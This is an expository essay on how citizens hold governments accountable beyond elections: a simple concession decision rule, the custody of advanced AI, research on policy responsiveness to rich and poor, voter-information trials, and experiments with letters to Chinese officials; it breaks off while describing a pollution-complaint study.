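# Accountability Mechanisms Beyond Elections and the Custody of Advanced AI

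## What accountability means and when a threat from citizens works

Accountability is the ability to demand an explanation from someone in power and to penalize them if the explanation is unsatisfactory. Elections are the most familiar way to hold a government accountable, but there are others. Workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money, soldiers can refuse orders, judges can strike down a decree, and journalists can publish what ministers would rather hide. Each of these is an accountability channel, a way for a particular group to penalize a government. Such channels exist in democracies and, less consistently, in autocracies, where citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections.

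Many of the channels are effective because governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight and administer. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work of skilled people, including in government and the security forces, could in principle supply much of that labor instead. This raises the questions of which channels would survive and who should control the AI.

### Accountability and responsiveness

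Most definitions of accountability combine information with sanctions. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, gave an example of accountability in name only. Stalin was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, but a member who demanded an account from him would soon have been killed. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, set out five conditions: an agent who gives the account, a domain that the account covers, a principal who receives it, the principal's right to demand information and justification, and the principal's right to punish an agent who fails to supply them. That right to punish can be narrow. An ombudsman can typically use the courts against an office that withholds an explanation but cannot punish the underlying decision, and Lindberg still counts this as accountability.

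Scholars disagree about whether plain pressure counts as accountability. Grant and Keohane (2005) argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that accountability requires general recognition of a standard and of one party's right to judge another by it. By this definition, a state that forces a rival to back down or bargains hard over tariffs constrains the other state without holding it accountable. Keohane (2006) preferred to treat pressure from markets, peers and the public as a second type of accountability, even though nobody has a specific entitlement to an answer in these cases, and added that the disagreement was not very important in substance. The wider usage is more convenient for studying what restrains rulers, since a general strike can stop a government whether or not the law recognizes a right to strike.

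Responsiveness is the degree to which a government does what citizens ask or want, whatever its motive. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, call a government responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens signal they prefer, whether through polls, demonstrations, letters or votes. They call it accountable if citizens can tell when it serves them and can sanction it accordingly. They observe that a dictator who knows what people want and wishes to provide it can do so, but that citizens then depend on luck in who the dictator is. Chen, Pan and Xu make the same distinction in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, a field experiment on Chinese county governments, in a footnote that cites Grant and Keohane. Officials may respond out of benevolence or because their goals match those of citizens, whereas accountability depends on someone's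 ability to sanction them. Under a benevolent ruler, responsiveness and accountability can look identical for years. The difference becomes visible when the ruler's preferences change or a less benevolent successor takes over.

An official can also be accountable without being responsive. A judge may deliberately rule against public opinion, but still publish reasons and remain subject to removal for misconduct. Grant and Keohane even say judges have a duty to resist the will of the people who appointed them when following it would bend the law. A promise alone also doesn't make a government responsive. The Accountability Research Center's *When Does Responsiveness Add Up to Accountability?* calls officials responsive only if they keep their promises, and uses "accountable responsiveness" for those who also explain what they did or failed to do.

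### Vertical, horizontal and diagonal accountability

Political scientists usually sort accountability by direction. Vertical accountability runs from citizens to rulers, chiefly through elections and parties. Horizontal accountability consists of checks on a government by other state bodies such as courts, legislatures and auditors. Diagonal accountability comes from the press and civil society. A policy brief from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate how political institutions work in practice, also counts protest as diagonal. Journalists can expose misconduct but cannot fine or dismiss a minister, so diagonal accountability works largely by informing and pressing voters, courts and legislatures.

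*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) uses the project's data to build an index for each direction of accountability, covering 177 polities from 1900 to 2016. The indices measure what institutions do in practice, not only what constitutions require. A country's scores can differ across directions. In 2016 Iran scored fairly high on horizontal accountability for a country with low accountability overall, because its oversight bodies were comparatively strong. Bangladesh scored low on horizontal accountability but close to the world average on diagonal accountability, because its civil society was active. In South Africa, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984 and diagonal accountability in 1990, with the release of political prisoners. Vertical accountability reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections.

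Still, the vertical and horizontal indices have a correlation of 0.72, and diagonal accountability correlates with each of them at above 0.8. That makes it hard to establish statistically which of the three restrains governments. The indices' indicators cover elections, parties, legislatures, courts, media, associations and free expression, but not whether the treasury depends on taxing ordinary workers or whether the army would obey an order to shoot.

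### The decision rule

That missing element is leverage: the power a group has because a government needs its cooperation and would lose by its withdrawal. Grant and Keohane point out that accountability always operates after the fact but can deter in advance, since rulers anticipate sanctions. A simple rule captures the anticipation. Let *p* be the chance that citizens carry out a sanction if the ruler refuses them, *L* the ruler's loss if they do, and *C* the cost of conceding. A ruler who looks only at these costs concedes when

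*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a government would lose 10 units of whatever it cares about by granting railway workers' demand, and 100 if they went on strike. If *p* is the probability that they strike after a refusal, the expected loss from refusing is 100 times *p*, so the threat works only when *p* is above 10 percent. If automated trains keep most of the freight moving and reduce the loss from a strike to 20, *p* must exceed 50 percent. If that loss falls below 10, the threat fails even when the workers are united and certain to strike.

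Automation could also change the other terms. If it made the government so rich that the concession felt like a cost of 2 instead of 10, then with a strike loss of 20 the threshold would return to 10 percent. The threshold depends on the ratio of *C* to *L*, so the outcome can't be predicted from *L* alone.

Strictly, *p* is how much refusing, rather than conceding, raises the probability of a sanction. If a ruler expects a 30 percent chance of an uprising after refusing and a 25 percent chance after conceding, *p* is only 5 percentage points. Suppose the ruler would lose 100 in an uprising and 10 by conceding. Conceding reduces the expected loss from an uprising by only 5, so the ruler refuses even though the danger is real. Citizens who would punish the government either way give it no reason to yield. Sanctions also often hurt those who impose them, as Keohane noted, and strikers who lose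 wages or risk prison may not follow through.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) contains the published model closest to the rule. In this game, a government has taken from a citizen something worth 1. The citizen can exit, stay loyal and accept the loss, or use "voice" to ask for the benefit back, which lowers the citizen's payoff. Exit includes emigrating, shifting assets, working less and voting against the government. The government gives the benefit back only if the citizen would otherwise exit and the government values the citizen's loyalty at more than 1. In the rule's terms, *C* is 1, and *p* is either zero or one because the players know each other's payoffs. In actual politics *p* is usually in between, partly because people struggle to act together. Clark and colleagues leave out this difficulty to isolate the balance of power.

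In their game, citizens may stay quiet because they are content, because they are powerless, or because they are so valuable to the government that it never provoked them. Researchers therefore can't tell these situations apart by counting protests.

### What the rule leaves out

Besides conceding or refusing, a ruler can repress. Suppose repression costs *R* and reduces the chance of a sanction from *p* to *q*. The ruler then compares the expected losses from conceding (*C*), refusing (*p* × *L*) and repressing (*R* + *q* × *L*), and picks the smallest. If conceding means a loss of 10, a sanction means a loss of 100 and the chance of a sanction is 30 percent, refusing has an expected loss of 30, so a ruler who cannot repress concedes. But if police action costs 5 and reduces the chance of a sanction to 2 percent, repression has an expected loss of only 7, and the ruler represses. If the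 police action costs 15 instead, that loss rises to 17 and the ruler concedes. Any technology that makes policing cheaper can therefore defeat a threat even if the citizens' economic value stays the same.

Repression can also backfire on a government that needs people, and the payoffs in the game by Clark and colleagues show how. Take a citizen whose loyalty is worth 5 to the government, for whom exit is worth 0.3 and voice costs 0.2. The citizen speaks up, recovers the benefit, and the government ends with 5. If harsher punishment raises the cost of voice to 0.8, speaking up is no longer worthwhile, the citizen exits in silence, and the government ends with only the 1 it took. If the government blocks the exit instead, so that leaving is worth nothing, the citizen stays and the government ends with 6. In this model, then, a dependent government gains from closing the exits, and loses by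 punishing speech while the exits stay open. (People who cannot leave may organize more fiercely as a result, which the model does not capture.)

The calculation is unnecessary when the ruler's own values favor building the clinics. Such a ruler loses nothing by conceding and would build them even if *p* were zero, so the ruler is responsive to citizens without being accountable to them.

A ruler acts on estimates of *p* and *L*, which may be wrong, so an isolated ruler may dismiss a serious threat and a nervous one may yield to a bluff. Norms work partly through *p*, since people are more willing to punish a government they think has broken a shared norm. Norms also influence officials directly. For example, a minister may obey a court out of duty, without considering the consequences of disobedience. These quantities are hard to measure in advance, so the rule is better at showing whether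 a change makes a threat more or less likely to work than at predicting a particular decision.

### Custody of advanced AI

If AI can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, control over the AI becomes a source of power in itself, so much depends on who holds it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AI might either give the state far greater powers of surveillance and control or strengthen private actors until the state loses its legitimacy and ability to govern.

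Custody of advanced AI means practical control over an AI system, and it has four parts. The first is the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the system behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the system. The second is the computers in the data centers where the system runs, and their operator can switch it off there. The third is training, which shapes what the system will do and refuse, possibly in ways that later users fail to notice. The fourth is authority to instruct, the right to give the system its day-to-day tasks.

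Different people can hold different parts of custody. For example, one company might train a model and keep the weights, a second might own the data center, and a ministry's officials might instruct the model under contract. If the ministry starts using the model to spy on the opposition, the data center's owner can cut the power, and the developer can withdraw the model or retrain it to refuse. Both companies have leverage over the ministry because it needs them. If the ministry held all four parts, no outside company could refuse it in this way.

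Dividing control has limits, though. A stolen copy of the weights ends the developer's veto if the thief has its own computers, and a developer that has handed over a finished model has little left to withhold. The holders may also collude. Grant and Keohane, writing about networks of officials from different governments, called diversity among the parties a precondition for constraint. This applies here too, since two companies that depend on the same ministry's contracts may not restrain it much.

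### Why elections alone do not settle the matter

If an elected government had full custody of advanced AI and abused that power, voters could remove it, but this is a blunt sanction. Elections come years apart, and an AI workforce could do a great deal within one term. Between elections, as Manin and colleagues note, citizens may criticize the government and make demands of it, but cannot give it legally binding instructions.

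A vote also combines many issues into a single choice. Manin and colleagues imagine an electorate in which 52 percent want more social spending and 51 percent want more military spending, so separate votes would raise both. But when the choice is between raising both and leaving both alone, 45 percent prefer to leave them alone, 36 percent prefer the increases, and the rest are indifferent. Which policy "the majority" wants depends on how the ballot groups the issues. Voters must also use the same ballot to choose a promising government and to punish a bad one, which Wikisum, a site of reading notes, summarizes as one instrument for two goals. A government could misuse AI and still win because its opponents have a worse economic plan.

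Secrecy is a further obstacle. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (2012) write in *Elections and Representation* that politicians know things and take actions that citizens cannot observe, or can monitor only with effort or expense. The orders that a security service gives to an AI system would be an extreme case, because voters cannot punish anyone for orders that remain secret. An auditor, a court, a reporter or an insider has to find out about them first.

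Finally, an election sanctions a ruler only if the loser leaves. In the rule, *p* is therefore the chance of defeat multiplied by the chance that defeat leads to removal. A president who sees a 60 percent chance of losing, and a 50 percent chance of having to leave after a loss, faces a *p* of 30 percent. If a defeated president stays, removal depends on the officials who certify the count, the judges who uphold it, and the soldiers and police who stop taking orders. Their refusal to cooperate matters only as long as the president cannot govern without them.

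## How far elected governments follow public opinion

If the threat of losing office disciplines elected governments, what they do should at least partly reflect what voters want. Political scientists have measured how closely it does for decades. A reanalysis published in May 2026 has undercut their best-known finding, that American governments follow the preferences of the affluent and ignore almost everyone else's.

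### How researchers measure responsiveness

The usual method starts with old opinion polls. A researcher collects questions that asked people whether they favored a particular change, such as a tax cut, and checks whether the government made the change within the next few years. The researcher then fits the equation

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

where *Policy* is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't, *Preferences* is the level of support, and *e* is everything else that affected the outcome. The slope, β, shows how much the chance of a change rises with support, and researchers read it as responsiveness. The intercept, α, captures how readily changes happen regardless of support. Suppose proposals with 30 percent support pass 20 percent of the time, and proposals with 70 percent support pass 40 percent of the time. The slope is then half a percentage point for each point of support.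 A government that passed 30 percent of proposals whatever people thought of them would have a slope of zero.

A positive correlation between public opinion and policy doesn't prove that governments follow opinion. It could arise because politicians gave voters what they wanted, because politicians persuaded voters to support plans the politicians already had, or because a recession or a war changed both. Pollsters also tend to ask about proposals already under public discussion, so ideas that powerful people keep off the agenda altogether never enter the data.

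### The case that average citizens don't count

Martin Gilens, an American political scientist, built the largest dataset of this kind for the United States. It covers 1,779 proposed policies that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and recorded whether the change took place within four years.

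Across all the proposals, greater support went with a higher chance of adoption for every income group. The slope was 0.31 for the 10th percentile and 0.49 for the 90th. Gilens used a logistic version of the equation, so these are not percentage points. But the rich and the poor mostly want the same things. Across the proposals, support at the 90th percentile correlated at 0.84 with support at the 10th and at 0.94 with support at the median. A government that followed only the preferences of the affluent would therefore often do what other groups wanted too.

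To solve this problem, Gilens kept only the proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the comparison of the 10th and 90th percentiles, that left 723. The slope for the affluent stayed at 0.46, while that for the poor fell to 0.02. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reproduced these figures exactly. By these estimates, when support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption rises from about 20 to 47 percent. The same increase among the poor raises it from 34 to 35 percent. People at the median did no better than the poor when they disagreed with the affluent, with a slope of −0.01 across 322 proposals.

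In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) included average citizens, economic elites and organized interest groups in a single statistical model. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy, while economic elites and business groups have a good deal. They specify "independent" because they accept that average citizens often get what they want, but claim that this happens when the affluent want it too.

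### Simpson's paradox

Enns argues that keeping only the disputed proposals distorted the result. A small example shows part of the problem. It comes from a reader's comment on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, a blog post in which the statistician Andrew Gelman questions Enns about the article. The example has four proposals and two groups of equal size.

| Poor in favor | Rich in favor | Chance of passing if both groups count equally | Chance of passing if only the rich count |
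|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a researcher included only the two proposals that divide the rich and the poor, the government that counts both groups equally would appear to ignore everybody. Support among the poor is 30 percent for one proposal and 70 percent for the other, but both have a 50 percent chance of passing, so the slope for the poor is zero. The same is true for the rich. With all four proposals included, each group has a positive slope of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of passing per point of support.

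Using all four proposals can make the poor appear to have influence when they have none. If the government considers only the preferences of the rich, the slope for the poor is still about 0.4, because they agree with the rich on two of the four. But leaving out the proposals on which they agree can hide real influence.

The example gives a slope of zero for both groups, whereas Gilens found a slope of zero for the poor and a steep one for the rich. To explain the difference, Enns points out that, at the same level of support, proposals the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass than proposals the poor liked more. The next four invented proposals follow that pattern, with a 20-point gap between the two groups' support in each.

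| Who likes it more | Poor in favor | Rich in favor | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Among the proposals that the rich like more, another 20 points of support from the poor raises the chance of passing by 10 points. The same is true among the proposals that the poor like more. But with all four together, the chance averages 40 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor are in favor. The line for the poor is therefore flat, while the line for the rich still slopes upward. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds inside each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

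Enns tested whether this had happened in Gilens's data in three ways. He first simulated 1,000 datasets in which the opinions of the poor and the affluent had the same effect on policy, with a true slope of 0.164 for each group. Gilens's method gave slopes of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the published result. Next, he trimmed the real data so that support had the same distribution among proposals the affluent liked more than the other group did and proposals they liked less. The slope for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.44, and Enns reports a rise from −0.01 to 0.66 for people at the median income. Finally, he kept all 723 proposals and added a term for whether the affluent liked a proposal more than the poor did. The slopes became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. In the same test for people at the median income, their slope was only 0.25 and not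 statistically distinguishable from zero.

Researchers who applied the same filter to men and women found that policy had no relation, or a negative one, to what women wanted. This is strange because women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men. When the researchers included the extra term, the relation for women became positive in both datasets.

These results don't prove that American governments respond to the poor. When Enns simulated policymaking in which only the rich had any influence, his corrected methods still found a slope of about 0.3 for the poor. Two different kinds of government would produce exactly the four outcomes in the second set of invented proposals. One ignores the poor and gives every proposal a 15 percent chance of adoption, plus half a point for each percentage point of support among the rich. The other gives every proposal a 10 percent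 chance, plus a quarter of a point for each percentage point of support in each group, and adds 10 more points if the rich like the proposal better than the poor do. Enns concludes that the two groups' opinions are too similar to tell from these data whose opinion counts.

The single model that Gilens and Page used produces a negative slope for average citizens unless the researcher corrects for errors in measuring opinion. Gilens and Page called that negative slope implausible, but Enns found that the corrected estimate depends heavily on the size of the correction, which nobody knows.

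He therefore looked at the public as a whole, using all 1,779 proposals and the positions of 43 interest groups. Public support strongly predicted adoption even after he accounted for those groups. With every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the slope was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. The difference between the public and business was within the margin of error. This is good evidence that policy and general opinion move together. It's weaker evidence against Gilens than it first appears, because the whole public's opinion correlates at 0.95 with that of the 90th income percentile, so a government that listened only to the affluent would also look responsive to the public.

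### Whether the affluent still have an advantage

Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. If proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than others do, he thought, that is close to what most people took from Gilens. He also thought readers had always understood "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative claim.

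Enns answered that a higher intercept isn't obviously an advantage. In 1986, for example, pollsters asked about cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Only 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor were in favor. Because the affluent liked this proposal more than the poor did, it belongs to the set with the better chance of passing. Enns asks how the affluent could benefit from a better chance of passing a policy that 83 percent of them did not support.

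The two positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. The affluent can have an advantage over the poor without getting what they want. Passing the Medicare cut, for example, would have gone against the wishes of most of the affluent and even more of the poor. Enns's first simulation also includes a bonus for proposals that the affluent like more, which he copied from the real data. The simulation shows that the published slopes are compatible with equal slopes for rich and poor, but it does not establish where the bonus comes from. The affluent might cause it, or they might happen to agree with whoever does, such as business lobbies, party leaders or the very wealthy.

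How much any advantage matters also depends on how often the groups disagree. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard 2021) describes an analysis of Gilens's data by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in which the affluent and the middle were on opposite sides of only about one in ten proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle on 47 percent. In the earlier *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns examined the policies that people strongly favored, where Gilens had found the affluent twice as likely to succeed. Giving the middle the same success rate would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades, or 1.1 percent of the proposals.

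Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that frequent agreement between ordinary citizens and richer people is not enough. If citizens get their way only when richer people happen to agree, their government is responsive but they have little leverage over it.

These data also can't be used to measure the influence of billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could make between them. Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires within the affluent group. For the data to capture that influence, the opinions of the 90th percentile would have to serve as a proxy for those of the very rich. Enns compared the opinions of the general public with those of a sample of wealthy people in the Chicago area,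 whose median wealth was $7.5 million, and found a correlation of 0.67 across 66 policy questions. If the figures from the two surveys are comparable, the 90th percentile's correlation with the very rich can be at most about 0.88, which is lower than its correlation of 0.94 with the median.

Billionaires may well have enormous influence, and both Enns and Gelman expect influence to rise steeply at the top, but measuring it would require different data. *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness*, WEALTHPOL's summary of the same systematic review, notes that its author knew of no published work on how responsiveness varies with wealth, because surveys rarely ask about both assets and policy preferences.

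### Evidence from other democracies

The affluent might have less of an advantage outside the United States, which has expensive, privately funded campaigns, weak unions and high inequality. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2023) tested this using about 3,000 policy proposals from thirty European countries between 1978 and 2017 and surveys of roughly two million people. They measured how many people in each income group got the outcome they preferred, rather than estimating slopes. If a change was adopted within five years, they counted the share of the group that had favored it; otherwise, they counted the share that had opposed it.

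On average, 53.7 percent of the poorest fifth got their preferred outcome, compared with 55.1 percent of the middle three-fifths and 57.1 percent of the richest fifth. The gap between rich and poor is small but persistent, with the rich doing better on 64 percent of the proposals and in 92 percent of the years. Differences between countries were larger than differences between income groups within them. The poor got their way just over half the time in Switzerland and about 58 percent of the time in Denmark and Portugal, which is above the European average for the rich. Part of the gap may exist because the poor favored change somewhat more and governments often leave things as they are.

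Persson and Sundell also tested four common explanations: economic inequality, weak rules on campaign donations, low union membership and low turnout. None was significantly related to the size of the gap. However, their models compare each country with itself over time, and turnout and union membership usually change slowly, so the models could easily miss a modest effect.

Elkjær and Klitgaard's review collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies that compared income groups. In two-thirds of the comparisons between rich and poor, policy followed the rich more closely. It followed the poor more closely in 12 percent and treated the groups about equally in 5 percent, and the rest were ambiguous. The most common single result was that policy moved toward what the rich wanted and away from what the poor wanted. This is surprising because the two groups agree so often, but the choice of statistical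 model explains much of it. The predicted chance of this result was 8 percent when researchers analyzed each income group separately and 59 percent when they put several groups into the same model.

The bias was no weaker outside the United States. It looked stronger there when studies compared the rich with the poor, though researchers working on other countries relied more on the models that tend to exaggerate it. Elkjær and Klitgaard suspect a cause common to many countries. One possibility is that richer people follow economic news more closely, so they may call for more spending in a recession just as governments are about to provide it. Policy would then seem to follow their wishes even if nobody in government had consulted them. In research on 21 democracies that the review describes, short-term changes in social spending tracked the preferences of the rich, but its long-run level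 was closer to what the middle class wanted.

Taken together, this work suggests that policy in democracies follows general opinion to a meaningful degree, although better-off people usually get the policies they want somewhat more often. The evidence does not support the claim that everyone else has no influence.

### How much of this is due to voting

Elections could make governments responsive to public opinion in two ways. Voters can choose politicians who already share their views, or politicians can adjust their behavior for fear of losing. Some evidence supports the first. In the American research that Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed, Republicans favored the rich over the poor in about eight of ten comparisons and Democrats in roughly two of three, so which party wins makes some difference to the poor. It made almost no difference to middle-income people, whom both parties served less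 well than the rich.

The second way is harder to isolate because authoritarian governments also pay attention to public opinion, so elections can't explain all of a democracy's responsiveness. Differences in turnout also explain unequal treatment poorly. Most European countries have higher turnout than the United States but no less bias, and Elkjær and Klitgaard add that turnout gaps could account only for milder bias, not for findings that governments ignore the poor completely.

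Still, low- and middle-income voters are a majority and could remove a government that ignored them. Enns cites an argument by Bhatti and Erikson that politicians could safely ignore this majority only if its members didn't notice or didn't care enough to act. In terms of the decision rule, a politician has little to fear if bad performance barely changes the chance of defeat. Researchers can test whether voters notice and whether they act on what they learn.

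*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of Metaketa I, the largest coordinated attempt to test whether information about incumbents changes how people vote. Independent teams planned seven randomized trials in six countries and agreed on their methods and analysis before seeing any results. The Indian trial was not completed, leaving two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters accurate, nonpartisan information about their incumbents by flyer, text message or video. In Benin the information covered how active legislators were in parliament, and in Brazil it covered whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts. Other voters received nothing. After the election, the teams surveyed people about how they had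 voted.

Whether a fact is good or bad news depends on what the voter already believed, so most of the teams first asked people about their views of their politicians. These views had a correlation of only 0.05 with actual performance, so people had plenty to learn. The researchers expected good news to raise support for the incumbent and bad news to lower it.

Across 24,007 observations, neither good news nor bad news detectably changed the incumbent's share of the vote. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.62 percentage points for good news (95 percent confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19) and 0.36 points for bad news (−2.80 to 3.51). Turnout didn't detectably change overall either. Dunning and colleagues reran the analysis of vote choice in thousands of ways, and fewer than one version in a hundred gave a statistically significant effect.

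This is strong evidence that an ordinary information campaign, delivered privately to individual voters, doesn't move many votes, but it doesn't rule out small effects. The trials had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the votes of about 5 people in 100. A loss of 2 points, which is within the margin of error, can decide a close race.

The trials are much weaker evidence about elections themselves. Everyone in them, informed or not, lived under an elected government, so the comparison cannot show how politicians would have behaved without elections. The incumbents had already acted by the time the leaflets arrived, and the prospect of facing voters may have influenced what they did. Voters may also have been judging incumbents on things they knew without a leaflet, such as whether they had a job or whether the local clinic had medicine.

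How the information is delivered may also matter. Three of the teams also gave it out in public, where people could see that their neighbors had heard it too. Good news delivered this way had a large effect, though mostly because of one trial, and bad news still had no effect. Earlier research on published audits in Brazil suggests that local media can increase the effect of such information. Dunning and colleagues accept that much larger campaigns might work.

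In these trials, the information did not, on average, change what voters thought of their politicians' honesty or effort, so they had little reason to change their votes. Similarly, if an auditor uncovered a government's misuse of an AI system and made it public just before an election, the findings could change few minds. The trials did not test what voters do once they are convinced that an incumbent has behaved badly.

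## How autocracies respond to complaints and pressure

The leaders of Chinese counties and cities don't face competitive elections, yet many of their offices answer letters from the public. To find out why, researchers typically send the same request from an invented citizen to hundreds of offices, add a sentence to some of the letters at random, and compare the replies. Because the sentence is added at random, a difference too large to be luck must be its effect. Most of this research on autocracies comes from China, which has unusually capable local governments, so officials elsewhere may behave differently.

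### Letters to county and city governments

Chen and colleagues wrote to county governments through their website forums and managed to post in 2,103 counties, nearly three-quarters of the country's total. Posing as a man in need, they wrote that he and his wife had both lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school. Their residential committee had told them they didn't qualify for *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households, and he asked the county to help him get it.

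About a quarter of the counties received only this request. In some of the others, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that, if the government couldn't help, they would try to work out what they could do together. In the rest, he either warned that he would have to report the matter to higher-level officials or mentioned that he was a long-standing member of the Communist Party who had always followed its leadership.

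| Added to the letter | Any reply | Reply visible to the public | Reply with detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 18% |

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and the threat to tell superiors raised it by 8. Chen and colleagues made the hint so mild that most people who commented on the design expected it to have no measurable effect. The 4-point increase for party loyalty could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 10 points, so loyalty may still help a little.

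Officials were also more likely to answer in public when the letter hinted at collective action, perhaps because a public answer reaches everyone who shares the grievance. When the man threatened to go to their superiors, they had more reason to settle the matter quietly. Brush-offs, such as requests for a fuller address, were also more common after this threat, at 9 percent of letters compared with 6 percent of the plain ones.

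Replying takes an official little time, so under the decision rule even a small risk of trouble can justify it. If a reply takes an hour and a protest would take up 1,000 hours of the official's time, replying is worthwhile once silence raises the chance of a protest by more than 0.1 percentage points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how officials would react to a demand that took a lot of time or money to meet. Jinwen Wu later reran the main analyses under the supervision of one of the original authors, but used the same data, which checked the calculations without testing the officials again.

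City governments were at least as helpful. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent 1,225 letters through the "Mayor's Mailbox," a contact page on almost every Chinese city government's website. They wrote in five rounds between July 2012 and August 2013, posing as an unemployed person, a migrant worker, a recent graduate or an entrepreneur, and asked about welfare, the minimum wage, business taxes or how to start a company. They received useful information in reply to 43 percent of the letters. The rate was 46 percent for migrant workers and 45 percent for graduates, which counts against the idea that these mailboxes exist mainly to please the well-off.

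Cities with more strikes were more likely to send a useful reply, as were cities whose economies depended less on farming. For every extra 10 percentage points of the local economy made up by agriculture and related activities, the chance of a useful reply was about 3 to 12 points lower, depending on the statistical model. Government revenue made no clear difference once Distelhorst and Hou accounted for these factors. They suggest that governments answer partly to keep citizens writing, because the letters contain information the government wants. Fear of unrest also fits the pattern, but cities with many strikes may differ from quieter ones in ways the data don't measure.

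### The same letter in three countries

Distelhorst and Hou compared the 43 percent rate of service they found in China with results from similar experiments in democracies, where rates ranged from 14 percent for Brazilian candidates to 78 percent for American election officials. The rate was 52 percent for members of the US Congress asked about immigration and 33 percent for Italian local bureaucrats. But the experiments used different questions and involved different kinds of officials, and a Chinese mayor's office has far more staff than an American state legislator.

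Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023), in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, made a fairer comparison by sending the same inquiry to about 2,000 mayors' offices in each country. In it, someone hoping to open a factory asked where to find the rules on licenses and fees. In China 36 percent of the offices replied, in Germany 37 percent, and in the United States between 22 and 23 percent. The American figure includes replies to a second email, which the team sent to offices that hadn't answered after a week. Only 16 percent had replied by then, although spam filters may have caught some of the emails.

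Köhler and colleagues say that their design can't attribute the differences to the form of government, so the results don't show that autocracy makes officials more helpful. Germany did as well as China, and the Chinese cities had 430,000 residents on average, compared with 65,000 for the American ones. Within China, larger and richer cities replied more often, so size could explain part of the gap between the countries.

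City staff's reply rates were unrelated to voter turnout in both Germany and the United States, which suggests that staff don't answer letters to win votes for the mayor. However, the American turnout figures covered only 670 cities, and a mayor can face a close race even when few people vote. Costa (2017), in *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, combined the existing experiments on officials and found that elected ones were less likely to reply than unelected ones. Votes do influence some politicians. Distelhorst and Hou cite research in which elected representatives gave more help to people who could vote in their districts. But much of what these experiments measure is routine administration, which can be good or bad in both democracies and autocracies.

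The personal attitudes of staff also seem to matter. Chinese cities replied to men 6 percentage points more often than to women. In an international survey, 34 percent of Chinese respondents thought men made better business executives, compared with 9 percent of Germans. American cities favored their own citizens over foreigners by 16 points and German cities by 11, while Chinese cities treated both groups alike.

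Köhler and colleagues also found signs that Chinese officials were trying to satisfy their superiors. The offices were 9 points more likely to answer if the factory would make construction materials than if it would recycle waste, although 68 percent of Chinese people in the survey put the environment ahead of jobs. Promotion in China depends heavily on economic growth, which may explain this preference. Reply rates were also 4 points higher before a national congress around which many local promotions take place than after it. But the two sets of letters went out about a year apart, so something else that changed in between might be responsible.

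### Complaints about polluting factories

Because an official can reply to a letter without acting on it, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, measured whether complaints changed how much factories polluted. China requires its largest industrial polluters to run automatic monitors and publishes the readings hourly. In 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Although regulators could see which plants broke the limits, a third of the plants did so at least once in 2019.

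The researchers randomly assigned each plant to a group. If a plant in the public group broke a limit, a volunteer complained on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental bureau. For plants in the private group, volunteers made much the same complaint by direct message, through a government website or hotline, or in a call to the company. The team did not complain about plants in the control group. Between May and December 2020 the volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

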